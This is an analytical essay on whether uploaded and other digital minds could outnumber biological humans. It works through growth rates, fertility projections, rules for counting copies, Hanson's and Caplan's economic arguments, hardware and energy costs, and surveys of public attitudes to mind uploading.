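If there are initially 1,000 uploads and 10 billion biological humans, and the biological population stays constant (b = 0), biological humans will make up one per cent of the population when there are 990 billion digital minds. The number of uploads must therefore grow by a factor of 990 million. The number of years this takes is the natural logarithm of 990 million, 20.71, divided by the uploads' annual growth rate.

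| Growth of the digital population | Time to double | Time until the biological share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 13.9 years | 414 years |
| 7% a year | 9.9 years | 296 years |
| 10% a year | 6.9 years | 207 years |
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 30 months |

The last row is easiest to check by counting doublings. Thirty doublings multiply a population by about 1.07 billion, slightly more than necessary, so 30 are enough however long each one takes. Hanson thought that an economy of emulations might double every month. If the number of emulations grew at the same rate, biological humans would fall from nearly all of the population to one per cent in two and a half years.

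A forecast of two or three centuries therefore assumes much slower growth. Taking 300 years requires growth of 6.9 per cent a year, and taking 200 requires 10.4 per cent. The blog comment that predicted uploading within 100 years and a negligible biological remnant within 200 leaves a century between the two, which requires growth of about 21 per cent a year.

Growth of 7 to 10 per cent a year is still very fast by human standards. According to *Long-term population projections*, a demographic study by Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), the world's population doubled in 37 years in the mid-twentieth century. That is 1.9 per cent a year, and at that rate uploads would need about 1,100 years to reduce the biological share to one per cent. But 7 to 10 per cent is also only around a hundredth of the rate in Hanson's scenario. For the change to take two or three centuries, something would have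 to keep copying far below what the technology allows without ever stopping it. Scarce hardware, strict licensing or a shortage of people willing to pay for copies might do this, but any of these could also hold growth at 2 per cent, or fail to limit it at all.

The biological share would barely fall for more than a century, then fall quickly. If the number of digital minds grew by 10 per cent a year, biological humans would still be 99 per cent of the population after 115 years. They would be half of it after 161 years and one per cent after 207, so the fall from half to one per cent would take 46 years, well within a lifetime. A century after the first uploads, there would be about 22 million digital minds among 10 billion biological humans, and many people could reasonably conclude that the forecast had failed.

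Real growth would not be constant, but the final share depends on total growth, however it is spread over the years. A digital population that did not grow for a century and then doubled every month would bring the biological share to one per cent in the 103rd year. A long period without growth is therefore weak evidence that the biological share will stay high.

### Conversion without copying

Suppose instead that governments forbid copying but let each person upload once. Take a world with 125 million births a year, in which everybody lives to exactly 80 and then uploads. The biological population stays constant at 125 million × 80, or 10 billion. If uploads never stop running, their number rises by 125 million every year.

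The formula above doesn't apply here, because the digital population grows by a fixed number each year and not by a fixed percentage. But the share is still B / (B + D). After 300 years there are 125 million × 300, or 37.5 billion, uploads, and the biological share is

10 / (10 + 37.5) = 21 per cent

The biological share would take 7,920 years to fall to one per cent, even if everyone agreed to upload. If half of all people refused and died instead, the share after 300 years would be about 35 per cent.

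If uploads eventually stop running, the biological share might never fall to one per cent. With each upload lasting 1,000 years, for example, the digital population would level off at 125 billion and the biological share at 80/1,080, or about 7 per cent. In a steady world without copying, the biological share equals the fraction of an average existence spent in a biological body. Conversion can take the share much lower within a few centuries only if the biological population also shrinks.

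### Falling birth rates

The usual measure of fertility is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself without migration. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world's rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. It projected that the population would rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It put the probability of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent in the UN's estimate a decade earlier.

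These are still the UN's latest projections. [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter article, reports that budget cuts have pushed the next edition into 2027. That edition may well project a smaller population. The 2019 edition projected that the population would reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing, as Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) recounts, and the 2022 edition was the first to project a peak before 2100.

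The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the UN's population projections are still too high. In the abstract of their paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they write that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. They put the world's replacement rate nearer 2.2 than 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries. They also found that 37 countries had recently recorded 9.3 per cent fewer births than the UN had projected. This is good evidence that the UN has been slow to account for falling birth rates in those countries, but weaker evidence for a particular peak date, which depends heavily on still-growing countries such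 as Nigeria and Pakistan.

The UN projections end in 2100, but the years after that matter more for a forecast about uploads. Spears and his co-authors extended the projections with a model that advances each country's population in five-year steps, adding births and subtracting deaths in each age group. In the model, after 2100, every country's fertility moves by 3 per cent per step towards the same long-run level, and life expectancy rises to 100.

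If long-run fertility is 1.2 children per woman, as in East Asia today, the world's population falls to 1 billion in 2340 and to 500 million forty years later. At 1.4 children, it reaches 1 billion in 2370. Raising life expectancy to 120 makes little difference, because most of the extra years come after people have finished having children. This would not hold if medicine stopped ageing altogether, which a civilisation able to emulate brains might also achieve.

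Spears and colleagues calculate these figures by assuming that fertility stays this low, but do not claim that it will. The most obvious objection is that fertility may recover. A population worried about its own disappearance might change its customs, or pay parents far more than any country does now. The Conversation's *What pronatalists get wrong about population data* argues more broadly that projections more than a century ahead are usually wrong, because birth and death rates change unpredictably.

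So far, however, no country has recovered from very low fertility. Women sometimes postpone having children, which lowers the yearly birth rate without changing how many they eventually have, so the better test is the number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found no rebound in this number where it had fallen low. According to a blog post on their paper, *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), it has dropped below 1.9 in 24 countries, and no later generation in any of them has returned to 2.1. Romania's government once banned abortion and made modern contraception almost unobtainable, but even this raised births only briefly and had no effect on how many children women had over their lifetimes.

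Fertility could also recover without anyone changing their mind if, as Hanson expected, groups who value large families outgrow everybody else. *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, by Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, argues that the resemblance between parents and children does not guarantee this. A high-fertility group can restore growth only if enough of its children keep its habits and its own birth rate stays above replacement. Spears and colleagues cite evidence that the resemblance is too weak to raise overall fertility much, and that birth rates are falling in essentially every group researchers have examined.

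This evidence makes a return to replacement fertility unlikely in the next few decades. The UN puts the chance of a return within 30 years at 0.1 per cent for the 24 countries whose populations have already peaked and whose fertility is below 1.4 children per woman. The evidence is a much weaker guide to the next 300 years, or ten generations, because the modern record of low fertility covers only two or three. A small group with high birth rates would also have time to become a large one if few people left it.

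The timing of any recovery in fertility would permanently affect the size of the population. In Spears and colleagues' projections, if fertility starts rising to replacement level in 2125, the population eventually settles at about 8 billion. If the rise starts in 2175 after a period of very low fertility, it settles at 2 to 4 billion. In their central case, with 1.66 children per woman before the recovery, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7 per cent smaller.

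### Conversion with low fertility

To see how much low fertility would add to conversion, take the earlier world in which everyone uploads at 80, and let women have 1.5 children each, as in Europe today. Each generation is then 1.5/2.1, or 71 per cent, of the size of the one before. If a generation lasts 30 years, births fall at a continuous rate of

r = ln(2.1/1.5) / 30 = 0.0112, or 1.12 per cent a year

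Births start at 125 million a year, so after t years they are 125 million × e^(−rt). The biological population consists of everyone whose birth was less than 80 years ago. The uploads are the 10 billion people who were alive at the start, plus everyone born since then who has turned 80. Adding up the births gives, for any time after the first 80 years,

B = (125 million / r) × (e^(−r(t − 80)) − e^(−rt))

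D = 10 billion + (125 million / r) × (1 − e^(−r(t − 80)))

After 200 years, there are 1.7 billion biological humans and 18.2 billion uploads, so the biological share is about 9 per cent. After 300 years, there are 0.56 billion biological humans and 20.2 billion uploads, and the share is about 3 per cent. It reaches one per cent after roughly 390 years.

Conversion with low fertility can therefore come close to the forecast without any copying, but with far smaller populations. When the biological share reaches one per cent, there are about 210 million biological humans and 21 billion uploads, compared with 10 billion biological humans and 990 billion digital minds under copying. After the first two centuries, almost all of the fall in the share comes from the shrinking biological population, because hardly anyone is left to upload.

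The number of people also limits how many uploads conversion can produce. Spears and colleagues project that only around 26 billion more people will ever be born if fertility stays below replacement. With the 8 billion alive now, that makes at most about 34 billion people who could ever upload. Without copying, the biological share could reach one per cent only after the biological population fell below about 350 million.

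A decline on this scale would matter even if nobody built an upload. Spears and Geruso (2023) argue in *With a Whimper* that it could leave humanity too small to survive a disaster that a larger population would withstand.

### Which copies count

Each running copy counts as one person in all of these figures. Other ways of counting are defensible and can change the result more than a century of growth does.

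Paused copies are the easiest case. Suppose there are 10 billion biological humans and one billion running uploads, and each upload keeps 1,000 backups in storage. The biological share is one per cent if the backups count as people and 91 per cent if they don't. A backup does no work and has no experiences while it is stored, so it seems reasonable to leave it out. But then people preserved very cheaply in storage would not count towards the population until somebody switched them on, and the population could multiply overnight.

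Copies that run very slowly are harder to classify as paused or running. Karnofsky suggests on his blog, Cold Takes, that a temporary copy could finish its task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly to save money. Suppose 10 billion uploads each make one such copy a day, which works for an hour and then retires at a thousandth of normal speed. After a year there are 3.65 trillion retired copies. If all of them count as people, 10 billion biological humans make up less than 0.3 per cent of the population. If each retired copy counts as a thousandth of a person, because it lives through a thousandth as much, biological humans make up about 42 per cent.

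A computer might also run these retired copies in turns, keeping each in cheap storage for 999 seconds out of every 1,000. This would save much expensive memory, and the copies would notice no interruption. A census taken at a single moment would then find only 3.65 billion of them running. A census that counts running copies therefore also needs a rule for how long a copy can be paused and still be included.

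Conversely, headcount understates the share of experience that belongs to fast uploads. A billion uploads running a thousand times faster than humans, as in Hanson's typical case, live through a trillion years of experience per calendar year, while ten billion biological humans live through 10 billion. Biological humans are then still 91 per cent of the population but have only one per cent of the experience. At five times human speed, a plausible limit for early hardware, it would take 198 billion uploads to reduce the biological share of experience to one per cent.

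If digital minds include short-lived copies, the biological share of the population depends on whether the count covers a moment or a year. Suppose 100 million uploads each keep one assistant copy running at all times and replace it every hour. At any moment there are 200 million digital minds, and 10 billion biological humans make up 98 per cent of the population. Over a year, however, the uploads create 876 billion assistants, so biological humans are just over one per cent of everyone who exists at some point in that year. This difference is negligible in human censuses because very few people live for less than a year.

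Finally, the count depends on how near-identical copies are treated. If 990 billion uploads all descend from 1,000 scanned people, counting each family of copies as one person gives only 1,000 digital people on Earth. Few would count this way, since copies that have lived separately for decades would have different memories, jobs and friends. A compromise is to count a copy as a new person once it has lived separately for a year.

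Under this compromise, the count depends on how fast the number of copies grows. If the number grows by 10 per cent a year, about 90 per cent of copies will have been separate for at least a year, so the rule hardly changes the count. If it doubles every month, only one copy in 4,096 will have been separate that long. Of 990 billion running copies, about 240 million would count, and biological humans would still be 98 per cent of the population. But if those copies run a thousand times faster than humans, they live through a year in less than nine hours, and nearly all of them count.

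Counting every running copy once is the most practical rule for a forecast, because it doesn't require measuring experience or similarity. It is a poor rule for sharing out votes or benefits, since anyone with enough hardware could increase their share by running more copies of themselves. Measuring experience gives a better idea than counting copies of how much of life has become digital.

### Which assumption matters most

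The date depends most on how fast the digital population grows. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the case in which copying takes 207 years.

| Change | Years until the biological share is 1% |
|---|---|
| None: 1,000 uploads, 10 billion biological humans, 10% growth | 207 |
| Growth of 5% a year | 414 |
| Growth of 20% a year | 104 |
| 1 upload at the start | 276 |
| 1 million uploads at the start | 138 |
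| 2.6 billion biological humans | 194 |
| 35 billion biological humans | 220 |
| Each upload counts five times, for its speed | 191 |
| Threshold of 10% instead of 1% | 183 |

Halving the growth rate doubles the time until the biological share falls to one per cent. Starting with a thousand times as many uploads shortens that time by only a third, because it depends on the logarithm of the starting numbers.

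The two rows for the biological population cover a very wide range of demographic futures. Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov's *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300* projected 2.3 to 2.9 billion people in 2200 if fertility settles at about 1.5 children per woman, and 33 to 37 billion if it settles at about 2.5. Yet biological humans would become one per cent of the population only 26 years later in the high-fertility case than in the low-fertility one, and less than four months later if digital minds doubled every month.

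If the digital population stops growing, the biological share might never fall to one per cent. Suppose energy or some other limit allows no more than 100 billion digital minds. With 10 billion biological humans, the biological share would not fall below 9 per cent, however quickly the digital population reached that limit. It would reach one per cent only if the biological population fell to about 1 billion. In Spears and colleagues' projections, that happens in 2340 if fertility settles at 1.2 children per woman and in 2370 if it settles at 1.4. If fertility recovered in time, the biological population would not fall that far.

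## Whether there would be work and money for billions of copies

If the number of uploads grew by 10 per cent a year, it could reach 990 billion in about two centuries, but somebody would have to pay for the hardware. Hanson expects the uploads to pay for it by working. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, thinks parts of this argument are very weak. Progress in AI has since raised the more serious problem that there may be no jobs left for uploads.

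### How copying lowers wages

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have to earn its own living. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living on a contract lawyer's pay. She might agree even if the copy had to start in debt for its hardware, provided it could repay the debt and still support itself.

Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their pay. Copying continues until pay falls to the lowest amount that any capable uploaded lawyer will accept. Few lawyers need to accept that amount, because copies of a single one could fill most of the vacancies.

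A firm makes a similar calculation. It adds a copy whenever the copy's work is worth more than the cost of running it, and stops when another copy would no longer pay. Hanson described the resulting wage to Gizmodo as a sum of three parts:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost / number of trained copies) + premium

The hardware cost covers renting and running the computer. The premium is the extra pay needed to get two productive uploads to compete for the same type of job. Suppose that training a lawyer costs $1 million. Each of 1,000 copies would have to earn back $1,000, but each of a million copies would have to earn back only $1. The wage in any common job therefore ends up close to the hardware cost.

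Hanson estimated in *The Age of Em* (2016) that almost all wages would be within a factor of four of the cost of running a copy by the time 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Skill would no longer bring much extra pay, because a copy of a brilliant lawyer would cost no more to run than a copy of a janitor. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, an economics website, Hanson infers that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today.

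Temporary copies could make labour cheaper still. In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) described a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor remembers a leisurely life with two hours of work a day, but customers pay for very little leisure because only one copy has any. Hanson estimates that such copies would cut labour costs by a factor of two or three. He also expects some uploads to let anyone copy them for the price of the hardware, which would limit what everyone else could charge.

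The argument depends on cheap hardware, unrestricted copying, enough capable uploads who are willing to compete, and governments being unable to enforce a ban. Hanson starts from a lightly regulated market because he thinks economists predict such markets best. He accepts that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but he expects the necessary surveillance to be difficult. A milder rule, such as a minimum wage, could keep pay above the cost of hardware, as he told Gizmodo, but firms would then make fewer copies.

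Uploads could also restrict their own numbers. Software costs almost nothing to duplicate, yet companies can charge for it because they control who may copy it. A family of copies could likewise limit its own copying to keep its wages high, until a rival family with similar abilities began competing for the same work.

### How fast the economy could grow

Factories can produce machines quickly, but it takes about twenty years to raise and train a worker. In his 2012 talk, Hanson pointed out that giving one person 1,000 machines instead of 500 doesn't make them much more productive. A standard formula for economic output shows why:

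Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and L is the amount of labour. The exponent of two-thirds on L reflects the share of income that goes to wages in rich countries, according to Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*. Doubling K alone multiplies output by 2^(1/3), an increase of 26 per cent. Doubling both K and L doubles output. If factories can make workers as well as machines, the economy can keep doubling both.

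Hanson adds that computers have been getting cheaper much faster than the economy has grown. If most workers were computers, the cost of a worker would fall as fast as the price of computers. Wider use of computers would also lead to more ideas for improving them. All of this could happen even if digital minds were no cleverer than people.

He estimates the speed of growth in two ways. One is based on 3D printers that can print about half of their own components in three days. If factories could make the other half just as quickly, a printer could reproduce itself in a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks.

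Hanson's other estimate comes from history. The population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the population of farmers about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Growth sped up by a factor of roughly 250 with farming and 60 with industry. He argues that another such change would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months, so his figures support somewhat slower growth than he claims.

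In the book he settles on a doubling time of one month, which would make the economy 4,096 times as large after a year. He has since been less specific. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of his later essays, quotes him as expecting the economy to double every few months or faster after a roughly decade-long transition sometime in the next few centuries.

The historical pattern is weak evidence for any of these rates because it contains only two transitions. World economic growth has also slowed since the 1960s, even though the economy is now several times larger.

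### Caplan's objections

Caplan reviewed the book on Econlib (2016) and called monthly doubling its craziest claim. He argues that predictions this dramatic are almost always false, so careful readers should start with a very low probability and raise it only for very strong evidence. He thinks a printer that makes half its own parts and a pattern in ancient growth rates fall far short of that. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks to slow growth, including planning rules, scarce natural resources and essential tasks that uploads do badly and humans have to do for them. He would be amazed if uploads even doubled the present growth rate.

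Hanson replied that people could have made the same objection before farming or industry. He accepts that regulation and other obstacles would delay the start of the upload economy, but his book describes what happens after people overcome them. Caplan answered on Econlib that for the economy to double every month, people would have to keep overcoming new obstacles at an accelerating pace. He thinks one in a million would be a generous estimate of the chance of such growth, even if uploads existed.

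Suppose the world's buildings, machines and infrastructure are worth three years of output. If people reinvested everything they produced and nothing wore out, this stock would take about two years to double. To double it in a month, even if people still consumed nothing and nothing wore out, the economy would have to produce output equal to the value of its capital about every six weeks, roughly 25 times faster than now.

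Uploads could live on much less than we do. They would need computers, power, cooling and buildings to house them, and factories might eventually be able to produce all of these very quickly. But Hanson's evidence does not establish that factories could do so in a month.

Caplan also overreaches when he says, in a summary on Econlib, that the global economy will never double in as little as a year. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which bottleneck no amount of technological progress could overcome. Caplan's list of obstacles does not answer that, since most of them are only reasons to expect delay.

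Growth of 7 to 10 per cent a year over two or three centuries would be enough for the population forecast, even without monthly doubling. In an earlier post on Econlib, Caplan had already written that he agreed almost completely with Hanson that intelligent machines will vastly outnumber humans and earn only enough to subsist. On growth, they disagree most sharply about its speed.

Caplan also argues that owners could terrorise uploads into working harder. Hanson thinks that threats of pain motivate workers only in the most routine physical jobs, and that the most productive people today work for other reasons. Caplan replies that this evidence comes from people who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they worked quickly on a complex task in fear for their lives. Owners of uploads would also know unusually well how much each copy could produce, because they could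 compare it with other copies of the same original.

If Caplan is right about this, uploads would be much worse off than Hanson suggests, but their numbers could still be enormous because owners who used coercion would not need to find willing workers. Hanson notes that slavery brings little profit when free uploads already work for barely more than the cost of their hardware, but this would not deter an owner who believed that fear raised output.

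Caplan expects employers to copy unusually docile people, and says this would make most of the book's details wrong. Hanson answers in a blog post, *My Questions For Bryan*, that easy copying would still lower wages and raise growth, however robot-like the workers were. This seems right, because a firm's decision to make another copy depends on what the copy would produce and cost.

Bill Woolsey, a commenter on Caplan's review, asked what the uploads would produce, and for whom. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its workers need to subsist, which for uploads means computers, energy and cooling. Woolsey, still unsatisfied, wrote under a later post that human populations grew because people wanted sex and families, and asked why the biological owners of the economy would want as many uploads as possible.

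The upload population could reach billions even if no investor wanted that, as long as each expected a profit from lending money for one more copy. But somebody has to keep reinvesting the returns, and the population would grow more slowly if owners spent them on holidays and large houses instead.

### What an upload would cost to run

Hanson's argument works only if an upload costs less to run than its work is worth. In 2008 he guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars to build, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. With today's hardware, running costs would be a much bigger obstacle than one would expect from these figures.

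If an upload needs 20,000 H100-class chips, near the middle of the range given earlier, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run at a rental price of about $2 an hour per chip. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the upload's work would be 200 times as expensive at human speed and 40 times as expensive at five times human speed. No firm would make a million copies of a lawyer at those prices. There would also be too few chips, since all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026, perhaps equivalent to 40 million H100s, could run only about 2,000 uploads.

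Power would be an even harder limit. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so one upload needs

20,000 × 700 W = 14 million W, or 14 megawatts

before any allowance for cooling. Ten billion uploads would need 1.4 × 10^17 watts, about 80 per cent of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If this power came from a source other than sunlight, it would more than double the heat that the planet has to radiate into space. And ten billion uploads would only match the biological population of the earlier examples. To reduce the biological share to one per cent, there would have to be 99 times as many.

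The table shows how much more efficient hardware would have to become to run uploads on familiar amounts of power. It uses round figures of 20 trillion watts for all the energy people now consume and 3.5 trillion watts for electricity alone. The last column assumes, for illustration, that efficiency doubles every three years.

| Uploads and power supply | Power available for each | Improvement needed | Time needed |
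|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion, on today's total energy use | 2,000 W | 7,000-fold | 38 years |
| 10 billion, on today's electricity | 350 W | 40,000-fold | 46 years |
| 990 billion, on today's total energy use | 20 W | 700,000-fold | 58 years |

A human brain also runs on about 20 watts, which is good evidence that the improvement in the last row is physically possible. An emulation might not be as efficient, because a computer has to calculate step by step what happens naturally in a neuron, such as voltage leaking away. Engineers might avoid some of this calculation by building chips that behave more like neurons.

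In 1994 Hanson calculated that a brain running 260 times faster than a human's might use only 16 watts, but he assumed mechanical computers with molecular-size parts, which nobody has built. In *The Age of Em* he thinks reversible computing, which gives off less heat because it avoids erasing information, could eventually make uploads more efficient than brains.

Engineers could also simplify the emulation by training small neural networks to reproduce what each part does, then discarding the detail that takes the most computing. Some estimates of the computing needed to match a brain's abilities are about a thousand times lower than what a detailed emulation would need, so the reduction might be large. But a network that imitates someone's next few seconds of behaviour could easily fail to capture how they would change over ten years.

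High running costs are a weak reason to reject the forecast altogether, because computing could get much cheaper over a century or two. They are a much better reason to doubt that the number of uploads would grow rapidly as soon as the first ones worked, since it could take decades more before copies earned enough to cover their running costs.

### Artificial minds as competitors

Cheaper hardware would also make AI models cheaper to run, and they already cost far less than uploads would. A copy of a leading model might need 8 to 16 H100s, so the chips for one upload could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. An AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an upload would need several hours at $40,000 an hour.

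Better engineering could narrow this gap, but probably would not close it. Brains evolved within the limits of living cells, skull size and food supply, and they do many things that are useless for office work, such as controlling digestion. An accurate upload reproduces all of this, while the designers of an artificial mind can leave it out.

Economists often point out that a less capable worker can still find a job because of comparative advantage. If one person is better than another at both law and typing, both may gain when the lawyer concentrates on law and pays the other to type. This principle might protect some biological workers, whose brains can't run AI software, but it offers little protection to uploads, because they occupy chips that could run artificial minds. An upload's owner would lose money by keeping it at any task that an artificial mind did better on the same hardware.

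Hanson avoided this problem by assuming that uploads would come first. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far their field had come towards human ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent, and had not noticed progress speeding up. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in all. He therefore expected other AI to be less than halfway there when uploads arrived, so uploads' labour would be in demand for a long time.

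That was a reasonable way to forecast, but AI has since advanced much faster than those researchers reported. AI systems now hold conversations, write working programs and draft legal documents, while nobody has emulated even a worm.

These systems are not yet full replacements for skilled workers. But even the optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and AI would have to improve very little before then for Hanson's order of events to hold. That would most plausibly happen if governments restricted advanced artificial minds as dangerous but allowed uploads because they trusted human minds more. Such a rule would have to last for decades and cover most of the world, and uploads would still have to become cheaper than biological workers.

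Otherwise, uploads might find work only where customers specifically wanted a human mind. Some people might prefer an uploaded therapist, priest or novelist, or pay to talk to an upload of somebody famous. Hanson makes a similar point about biological workers, whom rich people might still hire as servants or entertainers. Such jobs could support many uploads, but 10 billion biological customers would each have to keep an average of 99 uploads employed to support 990 billion.

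### Uploading for other reasons

People might upload without expecting to earn anything, most obviously to live longer, and someone who was dying might spend a fortune on it. At $40,000 an hour, running an upload costs about $350 million a year. An investor with $10 billion earning 4 per cent a year could pay for one upload from the returns. A person with $50,000 a year to spend would have to wait for the cost to fall 7,000-fold.

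Running slowly would make uploads cheaper. Hanson expects an upload's cost to be roughly proportional to its speed, which could hold if a thousand slow uploads took turns on the same chips. At a thousandth of human speed, an upload would cost around $350,000 a year. It would experience less than nine hours in that year, but could save money while waiting for better hardware.

A person who uploads to live longer needs only one upload, so this motive mainly turns biological people into digital ones. Such conversion alone lowers the biological share of the population slowly. For that share to fall to one per cent within a few centuries, people would probably have to want many copies for their own sake.

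Not every copy would have to make a profit, because some people and governments would want copies for other reasons. People already spend heavily on children who will never repay them, and a rich upload might likewise treat copies as descendants and leave each enough money to live on. A government might pay for copies because it wanted more citizens or loyal officials.

Even 990 billion uploads with no jobs might eventually be affordable. Suppose world output, now about $115 trillion a year, grows by 3 per cent a year for 200 years. If people then spend a tenth of it on running uploads, they can afford about $4,300 a year for each one, or 49 cents an hour. The cost of running an upload would have to fall about 80,000-fold from $40,000 an hour, which means halving every 12 years. By Moravec's figure, computing costs have fallen a thousandfold every twenty years in the past, which means halving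 every two years.

This shows only that such a population could be affordable. Someone would still have to want to spend a tenth of the world's output on it, when the same money could buy other things or run more useful artificial minds. Hanson's argument from wages is stronger in this respect, because it relies on the ordinary profit motive. Without that motive, the number of uploads depends on what rich people and governments value, which is much harder to predict.

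### If most digital minds are not uploads

If artificial minds count as persons, the forecast that biological humans will become a tiny share of all persons could come true without a labour market for uploads. Hanson's economic argument applies to any machine that can do most mental work and be built quickly in factories. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he models computers in general. They raise human wages at first by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, but can later lower wages by taking over most jobs.

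A forecast based on artificial minds would depend heavily on how people count them. One running copy of an AI model can handle many conversations at once, so it might count as one person, as hundreds, or as none. The hardware would also have to improve, though much less than for uploads. If each copy ran on 8 to 16 H100s, 990 billion copies would use roughly 300 to 550 times as much energy as the world uses today.

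Uploads alone are much less likely to outnumber biological humans 99 to 1. That would require artificial minds to remain less capable or tightly restricted, or people to pay for an enormous number of uploads that earned nothing. So someone confident that digital minds will take over most of the work has little reason to be equally confident that those minds will be copies of people.

Conversion combined with low birth rates is more robust, because it doesn't require any jobs for uploads. The 21 billion uploads in the earlier example could run on the energy people use today if hardware became about 15,000 times more efficient. But if there were also 990 billion artificial minds by then, uploads would make up only about 2 per cent of the population. Moravec hoped uploading would let people keep up with the machines, but in this case most people who uploaded would still live on savings or public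 support.

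## Who would stay biological, and what they would own and control

Digital minds could outnumber biological humans even if almost everybody refused to upload, because a few volunteers could be copied many times. But the number of people who refused would still affect how many biological humans remained, and the property and votes they kept would affect how well they lived.

### Who approves of uploading

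Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, ran four studies with 952 people in total. Participants read a story, based on an idea of Moravec's, about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his brain. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's function to a computer. His body then collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants answered questions about whether he had acted rightly, and the researchers averaged their answers into a score from 1 to 7.

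The researchers first surveyed 268 Americans online, then ran two experiments with 160 and 221 visitors to a public library near Helsinki, and finally surveyed 303 Finnish students online. In the first experiment, they varied where the scientist's mind ended up: a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. In the second, they varied whether his heart kept beating after his brain stopped, and whether the story described how he felt afterwards. None of these changes had a detectable effect on approval. With only 40 people per version, the first experiment could have missed a small difference, but one might have expected a large difference for the chimpanzee.

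Approval depended more on who was reading. In all four studies, people keen on science fiction approved more, and people who cared strongly about moral purity approved less. People with strong sexual disgust, measured by questions such as how they would feel about overhearing strangers having sex, also approved less. Disgust at germs and dirt made no difference. In the PsyPost news article *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo says his group keeps finding the link with sexual disgust and still can't explain it.

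These effects are modest. Each extra point on the seven-point science-fiction scale was associated with 0.1 to 0.3 points more approval. Among the students, science fiction, purity and sexual disgust together explained about 9 per cent of the variation. These are correlations, so giving people science-fiction novels wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who fear death or condemn suicide approve more of mind uploading, and infer that participants saw it as a way to extend life. The suicide result is doubtful because they describe high scores on their suicide scale as meaning acceptance of suicide, which would reverse the finding. Both links weakened once the researchers accounted for other attitudes.

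Religious Americans approved less than other Americans, but religion had no separate effect among Finns once the researchers controlled for moral values. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) tested a similar story on 1,007 English speakers. Average approval was 4.6 among people who thought death is the end, 4.2 among the uncertain, and 3.9 among those who believed in an afterlife. Even the believers were close to the middle of the scale, so belief in an afterlife alone seems unlikely to produce a general refusal.

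People who approve of a fictional scientist uploading might also not volunteer themselves. According to Futurism's *Why are we not surprised?*, citing a report in Fortune, only 19 per cent of lower-income Americans in one survey would want a technology company to download their mind into a computer, and the wealthy were apparently keener. This is weak evidence about what people would do if uploading existed, but because uploaded minds could be copied, a digital population could grow from far fewer volunteers than 19 per cent.

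### Why people might refuse, and later change their minds

A destructive scan kills the body, which is reason enough for most healthy people to refuse. Anyone who doubts that an upload would be conscious, or would be them, will think they are being asked to die for a stranger's benefit. Others will refuse because they believe they have a soul that no machine can copy.

The law could also discourage people from uploading. In most countries today, destructively scanning a healthy volunteer would probably count as homicide or assisted suicide. Even if a government allowed it, courts might treat the volunteer as dead. Their heirs would then inherit their house and savings, leaving the upload with no money, and their marriage would end.

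Most of these reasons are weaker for someone who is dying. Angela Thornton, a researcher at the University of Nottingham, studied public attitudes by telling participants the stories of two fictional uploaded characters. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, she reports that awareness of uploading has hardly changed in recent years, but that more people now say they would upload if their body were dying.

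Friends and work could affect the decision to upload as much as illness. A person whose husband, colleagues and closest friends had uploaded could visit them in virtual reality if they ran at a similar speed. If they ran a thousand times faster, a one-minute wait for a reply would feel to them like almost 17 hours.

People who refuse can also agree decades later, but a destructive scan is irreversible, so even a small yearly rate of agreement adds up. If 1 per cent of the remaining refusers agreed each year, 45 per cent of the original refusers would have uploaded after 60 years. At 5 per cent a year, 95 per cent would have. A poll in which most people refuse is therefore a poor guide to how many would still be biological at the end of their lives.

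### A group that keeps refusing

A small community could nevertheless become very large if it kept refusing and had many children. If one million people grow at a continuous rate of 3 per cent a year, then after 300 years they number

1 million × e^(0.03 × 300) = 8.1 billion

This is about as many people as are alive today. If 1,000 uploads grew at 7 per cent a year over the same period, there would be 1.3 trillion of them, and the refusers would be 0.6 per cent of the two groups combined. That is below the one per cent threshold, so the refusers would count as negligible even if they had villages, farms and schools all over the Earth.

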